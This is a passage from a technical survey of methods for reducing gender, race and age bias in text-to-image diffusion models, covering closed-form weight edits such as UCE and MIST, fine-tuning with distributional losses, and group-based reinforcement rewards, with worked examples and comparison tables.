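The edits adapted fairly well to related prompts. Editing "physician" also changed the pictures of surgeons and neurologists, while "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. After edits towards men, prompts that asked for a woman still produced one 99.7% of the time. Edits towards women had a slightly larger effect on prompts that asked for a man, which produced one 88% of the time, down from 94%.

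However, an edit that also affects images of surgeons can affect images of people it should not change. When Orgad and colleagues edited "developer" to produce more women, the share of women among CEOs rose too. Editing all 35 professions together, with a single λ, lowered the average deviation only to 0.48. A broader test made edits such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog", then checked nearby prompts such as "a cat". These gave the correct result 90% of the time before the edits and 68% afterwards.

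### UCE: a list of concepts to preserve

TIME's penalty protects all directions equally, whether or not anyone uses them in a prompt. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, lets the operator name the concepts that should stay the same. If the vectors pⱼ stand for these concepts, UCE minimises

Σ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

and the solution is

W′ = (Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ Wpⱼpⱼᵀ)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

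Another way to write the solution makes the side effects easier to see. Call the matrix in the second bracket M. Then

W′ = W + Σ (vᵢ* − Wcᵢ)cᵢᵀM⁻¹

With one edited vector c, the output for any other vector x changes by (v* − Wc) times cᵀM⁻¹x. This number measures how much x overlaps with the edited concept, after M has adjusted for the preserved ones. It should be 1 for the edited concept and 0 for everything else, but a single matrix can't achieve this for every x. TIME follows the same formula with λI in place of Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ.

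In this invented example, each vector has two numbers. The old matrix is the identity, so every output equals its input. "Doctor" is (1, 0) and "teacher" is (0.8, 0.6). The second number indicates how strongly the output suggests a woman, and the desired output for "doctor" is (1, 0.5).

| | "Doctor" | "Teacher" | An unlisted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before the edit | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
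| TIME, λ = 1 | (1, 0.25) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| UCE, "teacher" preserved | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.33) |
| The same, plus a weak TIME penalty (λ = 0.1) | (1, 0.40) | (0.8, 0.67) | (0, 0.58) |

TIME's new matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 1). The edit shifts the doctor by 0.25, half of the intended change. It also shifts the teacher by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, because the teacher overlaps with the doctor by 0.8. Teachers already skewed towards women, so the edit makes that skew worse.

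UCE's matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1/3) and meets both goals exactly. The teacher's overlap with the doctor now adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the teacher's second number. To keep the total at 0.6, the teacher's original 0.6 can contribute only 0.2, so the matrix has to shrink the second direction to a third. This also shrinks the vector (0, 1) to a third of its length, because nobody listed it. If that vector stood for "a woman", the edited generator would respond to that prompt much more weakly.

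The effect is milder in a real generator. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so an unlisted concept usually overlaps only slightly with the few directions that an edit uses. With fewer than 768 listed concepts, M also has no inverse. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by adding every coordinate direction to the preserve list, which works like TIME's penalty. The last row of the table shows the resulting compromise, with the doctor, the teacher and the unlisted vector all missing their targets by a moderate amount.

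### The debiasing loop

When UCE erases an artist's style, the desired output is simply that of a generic word such as "art". Debiasing requires a mixture:

v* = W(c + α₁a₁ + … + αₚaₚ)

Here a₁ to aₚ are the embeddings of attribute words, such as "male" and "female", and the numbers α₁ to αₚ set how much of each to add. The right amounts differ from one profession to the next, so UCE finds them in a loop:

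1. Generate test pictures for every profession on the edit list, and use CLIP to measure each group's share.
2. If all shares for a profession are within five percentage points of the target, move it to the preserve list.
3. For each remaining profession, set every α to η · (target share − measured share), where η is a step size.
4. Calculate the desired outputs, and apply the formula to the key and value matrices.
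5. Start again with the edited model, and stop when the edit list is empty.

Suppose 6% of the CEOs are women, the target is 50% and η is 1. The loop adds 0.44 of "female" and subtracts 0.44 of "male". If the next round gives 40% women, it adds and subtracts only 0.10. Step 3 of the published algorithm reverses the order of the subtraction, presumably by mistake, since this would increase the skew if η is positive.

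Moving finished professions to the preserve list reduces the number of test images needed and is meant to protect those professions from later edits. It also adds constraints as the loop continues.

Calculating new weights takes under a minute, not counting the time to generate test pictures. With 100 pictures for each of 35 professions, at three seconds per picture, a single round of measurement would take almost three hours, though an operator has to do this work only once.

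### UCE's results on professions

Gandikota and colleagues compared methods on a standard list of 35 professions, with 250 pictures per profession. The splits in the table show what the average deviation would mean for a single profession.

| Method | Average deviation | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.67 | 84/16 |
| debiasVL | 0.55 | 78/22 |
| TIME | 0.44 | 72/28 |
| TIME with a preserve list | 0.31 | 66/34 |
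| UCE | 0.22 | 61/39 |

UCE left half as much deviation as TIME. More than half of this improvement came from the preserve list, and the rest from UCE's debiasing method, including its separate strengths for each profession. TIME's deviation of 0.44 is close to the 0.48 that Orgad and colleagues found when they edited all professions together. When they edited one profession at a time, they got 0.28, which is much closer to UCE's result. UCE's main advantage is therefore that one model can hold all the edits.

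Results vary widely around the average. The figure for construction workers fell from 1.00 to 0.06 and for secretaries from 0.88 to 0.10, but for developers it fell only from 0.90 to 0.51. Some nearly balanced professions got worse, including counselors, whose figure rose from 0.06 to 0.40. In the paper's full table, only 10 of 36 professions end up within five points of an even split, although the loop is supposed to run until all of them do.

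Small test samples could explain part of this gap, because an uneven profession can pass the check by luck. Interference between edits is another likely cause. At 0.06, counselors should have gone onto the preserve list almost immediately, but later edits to other professions may still have shifted them, because the list enters the formula as a penalty that the other terms can outweigh.

The results for race are only example pictures. Gandikota and colleagues warn that attributes affect one another. Because "a native american person" already gives 96% men, adding that phrase's embedding to "doctor" is likely to increase the share of men too. An operator who balances race this way would also have to measure gender and correct both.

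### Interference between edits

Erasure experiments give a better idea of how many edits one model can take. Gandikota and colleagues removed the styles of up to 100 artists from Stable Diffusion with little effect on other pictures. At 500 artists, FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4, and the CLIP score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1. When the researchers erased only ten artists, they needed a preserve list of at least 500 others to keep the remaining styles almost unchanged.

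One test erased styles, reduced nudity and debiased professions in the same model. The average gender deviation was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for debiasing alone, so different kinds of edits can be combined with a modest increase in gender bias.

Applying edits one after another is harder than calculating them together. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) explains that each closed-form update adds a little noise to the weights, which accumulates over a sequence of erasures. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, also say that closed-form edits tend to lower picture quality, especially when requests arrive over time. Noise may accumulate in UCE's debiasing loop too, because each round starts from the previous round's weights, though both papers are about erasure rather than debiasing.

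Debiasing edits can also change pictures unrelated to professions. Park, Lee and colleagues corrected gender bias and then generated pictures from everyday captions. The FID between the corrected and original models' pictures was 7.73 for UCE and 1.09 for fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning after an edit can also interfere with it. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* applied UCE's gender edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on other material, such as pictures in the style of a manga series. Across six professions, the average score was 0.77 before the edit and 0.55 after it. After fine-tuning, it was between 0.49 and 0.61, depending on the training method.

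These scores are difficult to interpret because the paper defines them as deviations, with 0 as the ideal, but counts a change from 0.53 to 0.24 for teachers as the greatest loss of balance, which makes sense only if 0.5 is the ideal. Whichever ideal is used, the edited models stayed closer to balance than unedited models with the same fine-tuning. The edit weakened but did not disappear, a milder result than the paper's general conclusion that edits fail to persist.

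### Intersectional editing with MIST

Correcting one attribute can disturb another, so an operator may want to balance combinations such as "young woman" and "old man" directly. *MIST* (Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag, 2024) does this through a single text vector, the one for the end-of-text token. CLIP reads a prompt from left to right, so this vector can contain information from the whole prompt. When the researchers replaced only this vector with the one from "Asian male person with eyeglasses", the people in the pictures took on those attributes and the rest of the picture stayed much the same.

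MIST's edit uses the difference d between the end-of-text vectors of an attribute-specific prompt, such as "a male nurse", and the neutral prompt. With one difference for each group, it minimises

Σ ‖W′d‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term makes the outputs for the neutral prompt and the specific prompts more alike. Including a combination such as "Asian female" only adds one more d to the sum. The program changes the weights gradually, checks 200 pictures after each round, and stops when CLIP classifies equal shares of them into each group.

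As printed, this objective also has an exact solution, W(I + (1/λ) Σ ddᵀ)⁻¹. It has the same form as the correction debiasVL applies to text embeddings, except that MIST stores it in the weights. MIST could therefore have the same drawback, since a matrix that brings "a nurse" and "a male nurse" together may also weaken the effect of asking for a male nurse.

MIST needs no preserve list, which Yesiltepe and colleagues consider a practical advantage because the list supplied with UCE for editing a single profession has 225 entries. They also compared pictures of unedited professions, pixel by pixel, with the originals. MIST changed the pictures less than UCE for eight of nine professions, though for some the difference was small.

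For gender alone, Yesiltepe and colleagues report an average deviation of 0.13 for MIST, compared with 0.22 for UCE. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the figures for the other methods are identical to those Gandikota and colleagues had already published. MIST also appears to edit one profession at a time, while UCE's 0.22 comes from a single model containing all the edits. MIST did worse than UCE on some professions, such as construction workers (0.40 against 0.06).

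The intersectional tests covered pairs such as gender and age, and triples such as gender, race and age, with 500 pictures each. The shares were close to equal in most cases. Yesiltepe and colleagues compared these results only with unedited Stable Diffusion, so they don't establish that MIST handles combinations better than UCE. The counts for race also rely on CLIP's racial labels, which the researchers advise treating with caution.

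### Sparse edits

Most recent research on closed-form edits is about erasing concepts. Erasure is easier than debiasing in one respect, because an edit that goes too far still removes the concept, while a debiasing edit that goes too far replaces one skew with another, as happened with TIME's teachers. Success at erasure therefore shows that closed-form edits can change what a generator produces, but not that they can be tuned to control the shares of men and women.

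Novello and Tonello (2026) found in *Empty Space* that closed-form erasure weakens on larger generators. The key and value matrices have 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL. They suspect that UCE spreads many tiny changes across these matrices. Their method, SPACE, adds the sum of the absolute values of all the entries to UCE's objective. This penalty favours matrices in which most entries are exactly zero.

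The new objective has no one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations, usually 1,000 times. It moves the matrix in the direction that lowers UCE's part of the objective, then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and an entry of −0.04 becomes 0. At the end, 80% to 90% of the entries are zero, and on SDXL the edited matrices take up 188 MB instead of 630 MB.

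To test erasure on SDXL, the researchers removed Van Gogh's style and measured how often CLIP still recognised each artist.

| Artist | Before | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| Monet | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 58% |
| Warhol | 98% | 96% | 74% |

SPACE removed more of Van Gogh's style but damaged Picasso's even more than its target. When it erased Van Gogh and Monet together, Picasso's style fell only to 92%, so the side effects are hard to predict. Novello and Tonello did not test debiasing. Similar damage to neighbouring professions would be a serious problem in that setting, because a debiasing edit is meant to set demographic shares precisely.

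### Closed-form edits on current generators

SDXL still has separate cross-attention layers, so the formula applies to it directly. But *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* left UCE on SDXL out of its comparison because many of the edited model's pictures were grey or noisy. Novello and Tonello ran UCE on the same generator without this problem. The results probably differ because of the settings, such as the strength of the general penalty.

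Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 are harder to edit this way because they use joint attention, which *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) analyses. After the first joint-attention layer, the vector for "doctor" depends on the image being generated, so there is no longer a single vector c for which a program could calculate the right output in advance.

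*EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that edits designed for cross-attention don't transfer directly to these generators, and that adapted versions remove a concept only partially. However, it also found a roughly linear relation between FLUX's text embeddings and its attention maps. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), swapping the values between a prompt for a cat and one for a dog changed which animal FLUX drew, while swapping the keys had little effect. This suggests that edits to such generators should focus on the value matrices.

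Some closed-form erasure methods do work on FLUX. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) multiplies the weight matrix W by a matrix P, chosen so that PWc stays close to Wc for each concept c that should be kept. It reports strong erasure of objects, artistic styles and celebrities on FLUX.1-dev, with other concepts largely intact. UCE itself had some success on FLUX.1-schnell in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*. Human raters judged 50 pictures made with prompts that tend to produce unsafe content, and the number of unsafe pictures fell from 11 to 3.

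Kumar and colleagues replace a small layer that passes text information from the encoder to the rest of the generator, rather than editing the attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and the autoregressive generator Infinity all have such a layer. Its replacement is a trained network that splits the layer's signal into sparse features, and the researchers then disable the features of the unwanted concept. On FLUX.1-dev, this removed artistic styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the methods they compared it with. Like a closed-form edit, this is a lasting change to the model, but it requires some training.

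There is much less evidence about debiasing on these architectures. *HoloFair* (2026) found that many older methods did not transfer directly to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and chose UCE as one of two lightweight methods that did. A debiasing edit can therefore at least run on a current transformer, but the gender results for TIME and MIST come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and those for UCE also come from an early version with separate cross-attention layers. An operator of a newer generator can't assume that the same loop will reach the same balance, and would have to measure the shares again for every profession.

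## Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

The training loss in fine-tuning can include a measure of the proportions of men and women the generator draws, so that each update moves those proportions towards the target. The formula for a closed-form edit has no such measure, so an operator has to find the right strength by trial and error.

Ordinary diffusion training adds noise to a training picture, has the network predict the noise, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With the weights fixed, a picture of a male doctor produces the same error whether the other doctors in the dataset are men or women. The generator therefore learns the dataset's demographic shares only indirectly, and guidance can shift them again afterwards.

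Changing the fine-tuning data helps somewhat. Zaleska and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "a face of a young doctor", relabelled them "a face of a doctor", and fine-tuned a few layers with the ordinary loss. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered FD by only 5% for gender, 9% for age and 20% for race. *HoloFair* reports fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on labelled faces. An index of evenness across gender, age and race, where 1 is best, rose from 0.521 to 0.619, but a score for how attractive the pictures look fell from 5.79 to 5.34.

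Rewarding finished pictures one by one doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose pictures of women earn an average reward of r₁ and pictures of men r₂. If the share of women is q, the generator's average reward is

q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₂

The average reward is a straight line in q, the share of women. It is highest at 0% or 100% women, or flat if the two rewards are equal, so no fixed reward makes 50% better than every other share. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a toy model with nine groups, where a reward for one group concentrated the output on that group. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) makes a similar point about preference training, which usually compares two single pictures, and proposes comparing whole sets of pictures instead.

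### Assigning a target to each picture

The founding method of this kind comes from Shen and colleagues. Their distributional alignment loss turns a target for the whole batch into a target for each picture:

1. Generate a batch of pictures from one prompt. A face detector finds the largest face in each, and a classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to each group.
2. Draw a random list of groups from the target distribution, one for each picture.
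3. Match the list to the pictures so that the classifier's probabilities have to change as little as possible in total. This is an optimal transport problem.
4. Average the result over all possible lists. This gives each picture's chance of being assigned to each group.
5. Take the likeliest group as the picture's target, and its chance as the confidence. Train only on pictures whose confidence reaches a threshold C.

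For N pictures, the loss is

L(align) = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ), summed over pictures with cᵢ ≥ C

Here yᵢ is the target for picture i, cᵢ is the confidence, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the classifier's probability for the target.

Suppose four pictures have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 of showing a woman, and the target is 50/50. A list of four labels drawn at random from this target can contain anywhere from zero to four "female" labels. The closest match between labels and pictures always gives the "female" labels to the pictures that already look most female.

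| Female probability | Assigned "female" if the list contains | Chance | Target | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | At least one woman | 15/16 | Female | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | At least two | 11/16 | Female | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | At least three | 5/16 | Male | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | Four | 1/16 | Male | 0.94 |

Only the second picture would have to change gender, and its confidence is 0.69. A threshold above 0.69 excludes it, so training would only make the first picture more clearly female and the last more clearly male.

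Shen and colleagues do set the threshold at 0.8 for gender, but they use batches of 24. The same calculation then gives a "female" target to the ten most female-looking pictures and a "male" target to the ten least, and leaves out the four in between. If three of the 24 pictures show women, training pushes seven pictures of men towards showing women. If between 10 and 14 show women, no picture has to change. Training with this loss therefore allows the unevenness that a balanced generator would show by chance, whereas training with a fixed list of 12 male and 12 female targets would not.

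Two more losses limit unwanted changes to the pictures. The first penalises differences between each picture and the one the original model generates from the same initial noise, measured with CLIP and DINO features. When the target attribute is gender, this loss has a weight of 8 if the original picture already shows the target gender. Otherwise, the weight is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face, where the picture needs to change most. The second loss penalises faces that differ too much from the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

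### Why the exact gradient fails

To train on finished pictures, a program has to work out how each weight affected the result. This is difficult because the same network runs about 20 times per picture, and each run changes the input to the next. If θ stands for the weights, z₀ for the final latent and εₜ for the noise prediction at step t, the exact gradient is

dz₀/dθ = −Σ AₜBₜ · ∂εₜ/∂θ

Aₜ is a number set by the noise schedule. Bₜ accounts for how the prediction at step t affects all later predictions, and is a product with one factor for each later step. If each factor enlarged the gradient by half, 19 factors would enlarge it about 2,200 times. The earliest steps would then dominate the sum, and small differences in the factors would cause large changes in the sum.

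Shen and colleagues demonstrated this by trying to train a prompt to reproduce one fixed picture. With the exact gradient, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. Their remedy, adjusted direct fine-tuning, sets every Aₜ to 1 and removes every Bₜ:

(dz₀/dθ)adjusted = −Σ ∂εₜ/∂θ

The program effectively treats the latent at each step as a fixed input and leaves out the effect of earlier predictions on it. The result is no longer the true gradient, but removing Bₜ alone was enough to make the loss fall. Setting Aₜ to 1 made training more stable.

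Fine-tuning still requires a lot of computation. Training to reduce gender bias took 10,000 iterations and about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, even with reduced numerical precision and with intermediate results recalculated to save memory.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

In the main experiment, Shen and colleagues trained a rank-50 LoRA on the text encoder and left the denoising network unchanged. They used 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing, inserting each into the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". The table gives the average pairwise difference, measured with classifiers trained separately from those used in the loss.

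| Trained to balance | Gender | Race (four groups) | Gender and race combined | Similarity to the original pictures (CLIP-I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Joint training improved the average gender split from about 84/16 to 58/42. The remaining bias is smaller than the scores suggest, because even a balanced generator would score about 0.10 for gender and 0.06 for race with these sample sizes. The images matched their prompts as well as before.

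Balancing race alone raised gender bias from 0.67 to 0.74. Balancing race and gender jointly avoided this, but it shifted age, which was not in the loss. The share of people aged about 40 and over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%.

Adding age to the loss fixed that. With a target of 75% young and 25% old, the average share of old people reached 24.8%, while gender and race stayed as balanced as before. The share also varied less between occupations, with its standard deviation falling from 26 percentage points to 9. Every senator the original model generated was old, for example. Shen and colleagues applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because a target for age alone could be met by generating young white women and old Black men.

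The correction transferred only partly to other kinds of prompts. On 40 captions with more varied wording, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the jointly trained model had a gender bias of 0.32, and race bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Adding sports, styled captions and general descriptions of people to the training set helped in some areas, reducing gender bias from 0.37 to 0.18 for the descriptions and from 0.56 to 0.37 for sports. The researchers also noticed more faces that blended male and female features.

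Pictures of two or three people also became more balanced. Across all faces in pictures of three people, gender bias fell from 0.42 to 0.16. Equal numbers of all-male and all-female groups would give the same figure as mixed groups, so it doesn't show that individual pictures include both men and women.

### Five learned tokens, and a classifier that can be fooled

Shen and colleagues also compared the parts of the generator that they could train to balance gender.

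| Trained part | Gender bias | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| Five soft tokens before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Soft tokens are learned vectors like ITI-GEN's, but the same five tokens come before every prompt, so the initial noise still determines whether the picture shows a man or a woman. They contain only 3,840 numbers in this model, yet they did almost as well as changing the text encoder.

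Shen and colleagues recommend training the prompt tokens or the text encoder rather than the U-Net, because the U-Net can adjust individual pixels more directly. Of the parts trained alone, the U-Net combined low bias with the highest similarity to the original pictures. But training it damaged skin texture and produced pictures that the classifier assigned to one gender although the person still looked like the other. These misclassified pictures stay very close to the originals, which may explain the high similarity. Using separate classifiers for evaluation doesn't fully prevent such misclassification, since they may rely on the same details of the face.

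Even an accurate face classifier defines the groups narrowly. The loss ignores signs of gender outside the face, and the researchers warn that it could marginalise people with atypical features.

*AutoDebias* (2025) describes a simpler way to use a classifier. Training alternates between steps that bring the generated pictures closer to a counter-stereotypical target, as measured by CLIP, and ordinary reconstruction steps, which preserve the generator's general abilities. Training continues until the bias is low enough. If every picture gets the same target, the results will be balanced only if training stops at the right moment.

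### Many groups at once

Joint training on gender and race needs only eight groups, but 27 attributes can produce more than seven billion combinations. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, avoid targeting every combination separately. Their score is the largest gap between the generated pictures and a reference set:

MPR = max over c of |average of c in generated pictures − average of c in reference pictures|

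Each function c sorts pictures by their attributes, for example into old women and everyone else. An operator can limit the score to simple functions when there are too few pictures to measure every combination of attributes. The reference set can also differ between prompts. For programmers of ENIAC, an early American computer, the researchers used a reference set containing only women, since the original six programmers were women.

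If the generator trained only on the worst gap, it might first improve on gender, then switch to race and lose its progress on gender. To prevent this, the program keeps recent pictures and recent functions c in two buffers and trains on the gaps for all the stored functions together. It also uses the adjusted gradient and the CLIP and DINO losses from Shen and colleagues.

In a test on professions such as chef, taxi driver and nurse, the bias score for gender, age and race together fell from 1.89 to 0.25, and the score for gender alone fell from 1.18 to 0.08. The match between picture and prompt fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.30. The scale of the bias scores is unclear, because the published formula can hardly give more than 1 for two genders and a balanced reference, yet the gender score started at 1.18. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than the scores.

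### Training the text encoder without generating through it

Shen and colleagues' method spends most of its compute tracing gradients back through the sampler. *LightFair* (2025) avoids this by training the text encoder on distances between embeddings. For each occupation, it first generates pictures from attribute-specific prompts such as "a female doctor" and averages their CLIP image vectors. It then trains a LoRA so that the text vector for "a doctor" is equally far from the average female doctor and the average male doctor. As in Fair Mapping, the main loss is the standard deviation of these distances. Two further losses equalise how well each group's pictures match their prompts and keep the text vector near the image vectors as a whole.

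The groups here come from the generator's own pictures, so training needs no gender classifier. Backgrounds can distort the averages, but an extra step that emphasises the person over objects such as desks and doors lowered gender bias from 0.45 to 0.34 in an ablation.

| Bias score, 0 for equal shares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Race (three groups), Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
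| Gender, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Race (three groups), Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Gender, freely worded prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

*LightFair* proves that, under certain assumptions, equal distances give equal shares. The remaining bias suggests that these assumptions hold only roughly. According to the paper, the method's training burden is about a quarter that of comparable methods.

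During generation, the original text encoder guides the first quarter of denoising, and the trained one guides the rest. Using the trained encoder from the start added stray objects to some pictures, while switching much later left the bias almost unchanged. The paper describes gender as a detail that appears late in denoising, but its test suggests that the correction has to begin fairly early. The correction also isn't stored entirely in the weights, because the program that runs the model has to switch encoders partway through.

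### Two methods that look like fine-tuning

Iterative distribution alignment, the method on whose category Wan and colleagues and Zaleska and colleagues disagree, is guidance. He, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leave the generator's weights alone and adjust one coefficient for each group. The program combines the groups' text vectors according to these coefficients and guides the picture away from the result. After each round of 100 pictures, it updates every coefficient:

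a(new) = a(old) + α · (measured share − 1/n)

where n is the number of groups and α is a step size. An overrepresented group gets a larger coefficient, so the next pictures move further away from it. For the prompt "person", the share of men fell from 74% to 48% after one round and was 49% after two. Two rounds also made six skin types nearly equal. He and colleagues had first tried a form of reinforcement learning to find the coefficients, but it was slower and less effective. Their loop resembles UCE's, except that it stores the outcome as guidance settings instead of new weights.

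*Concept Sliders* (2023), by contrast, trains weights but doesn't set demographic shares. Training can start from pairs of pictures that show a concept before and after a change. It adjusts one LoRA so that adding it helps the network denoise the "after" picture and subtracting it helps with the "before" picture. Another version learns from positive, negative and neutral prompts. According to *FreeSliders* (2025), the user sets the slider's strength during generation and can leave the early denoising steps unchanged. A slider for age or gender therefore works like a steering vector. To reach a target distribution, an operator would have to choose a direction and strength for each picture.

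### Rewards that depend on the whole group

Reinforcement learning also avoids computing gradients through the sampler. The model generates several images for a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the denoising steps that led to the higher-scoring images more likely. The score can come from any classifier, including one that provides no gradient. Recent work uses a variant called GRPO, which compares each image's score with those of other images from the same prompt.

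Fair-GRPO, the method introduced with *HoloFair* in 2026, rewards pictures of underrepresented groups. If Nₖ of N pictures show group k, each of them earns

r = log[(N − Nₖ)/Nₖ]

With eight men and two women, each picture of a man gets a reward of −1.39 and each picture of a woman gets 1.39. With five of each, every picture gets zero. This avoids the problem with fixed rewards, because the reward for another picture of a woman falls as the number of women rises. For attributes with more than two groups, the program subtracts the average reward so that equal shares again give zero. It then adds up the rewards for gender, age and race, and a penalty keeps the generator close to the original.

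On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the evenness index rose from 0.521 to 0.677, compared with 0.619 for ordinary fine-tuning on faces. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it rose from 0.655 to 0.788. Measures of picture quality changed little. The paper argues that the generator did not merely learn to exploit the reward, because the index rose along with the reward during training. This is weak evidence, since the same classifiers produce both scores. A generator could raise both by making images that the classifiers mislabel, as the trained U-Net did with Shen and colleagues' classifier.

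Counting has another drawback. If the classifier labels every picture in a group as male, no picture earns the reward for showing a woman, even if one of them comes close. Onoda and colleagues therefore keep the classifier's probabilities and score a set of k pictures by the best example of each group:

G = Σ over groups d of (highest score for group d among the k pictures)

If the classifier were always certain, the expected value of G would be Σ[1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ], where q_d is the share of group d and k is the number of pictures per set. For sets of two pictures, a 90/10 split gives 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18, while a 50/50 split gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. For single pictures, the expected value is 1 whatever the split. With two or more pictures per set, it is highest only when all groups have equal shares.

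In the simplest version of their method, MultiMaxPO, each picture's reward is the amount by which G would fall without it. In the earlier example of four pictures with female probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the first gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 as the best example of a woman, and the last gets 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 as the best example of a man. The other two get 0. If the first picture's probability were 0.45, the classifier would label all four as men, but that picture would still get 0.25. The full version averages over many smaller sets and subtracts a baseline, which penalises pictures that repeat a group already present.

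Onoda and colleagues trained on 1,080 prompts about people, using a reward from CLIP, and tested 200 occupations. The table gives their fairness score for five racial groups, where 1 means equal shares. They measured it with FairFace, which they had not used in training.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.494 | 0.387 |
| Reward for each picture separately | 0.521 | 0.364 |
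| Reward based on counts | 0.561 | 0.474 |
| Reward for the best examples in a set (MultiMaxPO) | 0.771 | 0.581 |

Separate rewards barely changed the shares in the first two rows, which is consistent with the straight-line argument. MultiMaxPO also kept picture quality about the same on both generators. The smaller gain on FLUX.1-dev may be due to less training, since each step on Stable Diffusion used eight times as many pictures.

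However, the score pools the pictures for all occupations, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out. A second measure is how often a batch of 16 pictures includes all five racial groups. On Stable Diffusion, this share rose from 9% to 19%, but a perfectly balanced generator would reach 86%, so many occupations remain skewed.

On FLUX.1-dev, training on occupation prompts improved gender balance for occupations, but training on general prompts about people did not, because the two kinds of prompts leaned towards opposite genders. The method also can't add a group that the generator never draws, since there would be no picture of that group to reward.

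For generators that build pictures from tokens, training can directly compare the probabilities of different pictures. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning on prompts and pictures to secure quality, followed by training with a balanced preference loss. This loss penalises the model whenever it is more likely to produce a picture of one demographic group than of another.

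### Quality rewards can bring the skew back

Developers also fine-tune generators, usually without any demographic aim, using reward models that predict which pictures people prefer. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how such rewards affect the people shown. They kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted the initial noise to raise the reward, using prompts that named no demographic group.

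With two popular reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of pictures that had shown Black people showed white people afterwards, according to a classifier. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of pictures of women into pictures of men. In a test whose prompts did state gender and race, a third model, PickScore, raised the rate of sexualised or otherwise unsafe pictures by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men.

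The reward models also tended to give higher scores to pictures that matched the real gender makeup of an occupation. Fine-tuning the weights with the same rewards could therefore produce a similar skew, though the experiment changed only the noise. An operator who balances a generator and later tunes it for quality would have to measure the demographic shares again. Quality scores may also be misleading when used to check a bias correction, because a reward model that gives white faces higher scores may give a more balanced set of pictures a lower one.

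## What the comparisons show

Researchers who introduce a new method usually run the comparisons themselves. They tune their own method for the test and often run the others with published settings, so the new method tends to win. The comparisons are most informative when two teams measured the same method and got different results, because the difference helps show what a score depends on.

### Fine-tuning against four earlier methods

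Shen and colleagues compared their fine-tuning with four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 occupations. One of these, Concept Algebra (2023), removes gender directions from the network's noise prediction. The "ethical intervention" is the general fairness statement from Bansal and colleagues. The table covers the versions that correct only gender.

| Method | Gender bias | Equivalent split | Similarity to the original pictures (CLIP-I) | Prompt match (CLIP-T) |
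|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.67 | 84/16 | – | 0.39 |
| debiasVL | 0.98 | 99/1 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 80/20 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Ethical intervention | 0.56 | 78/22 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
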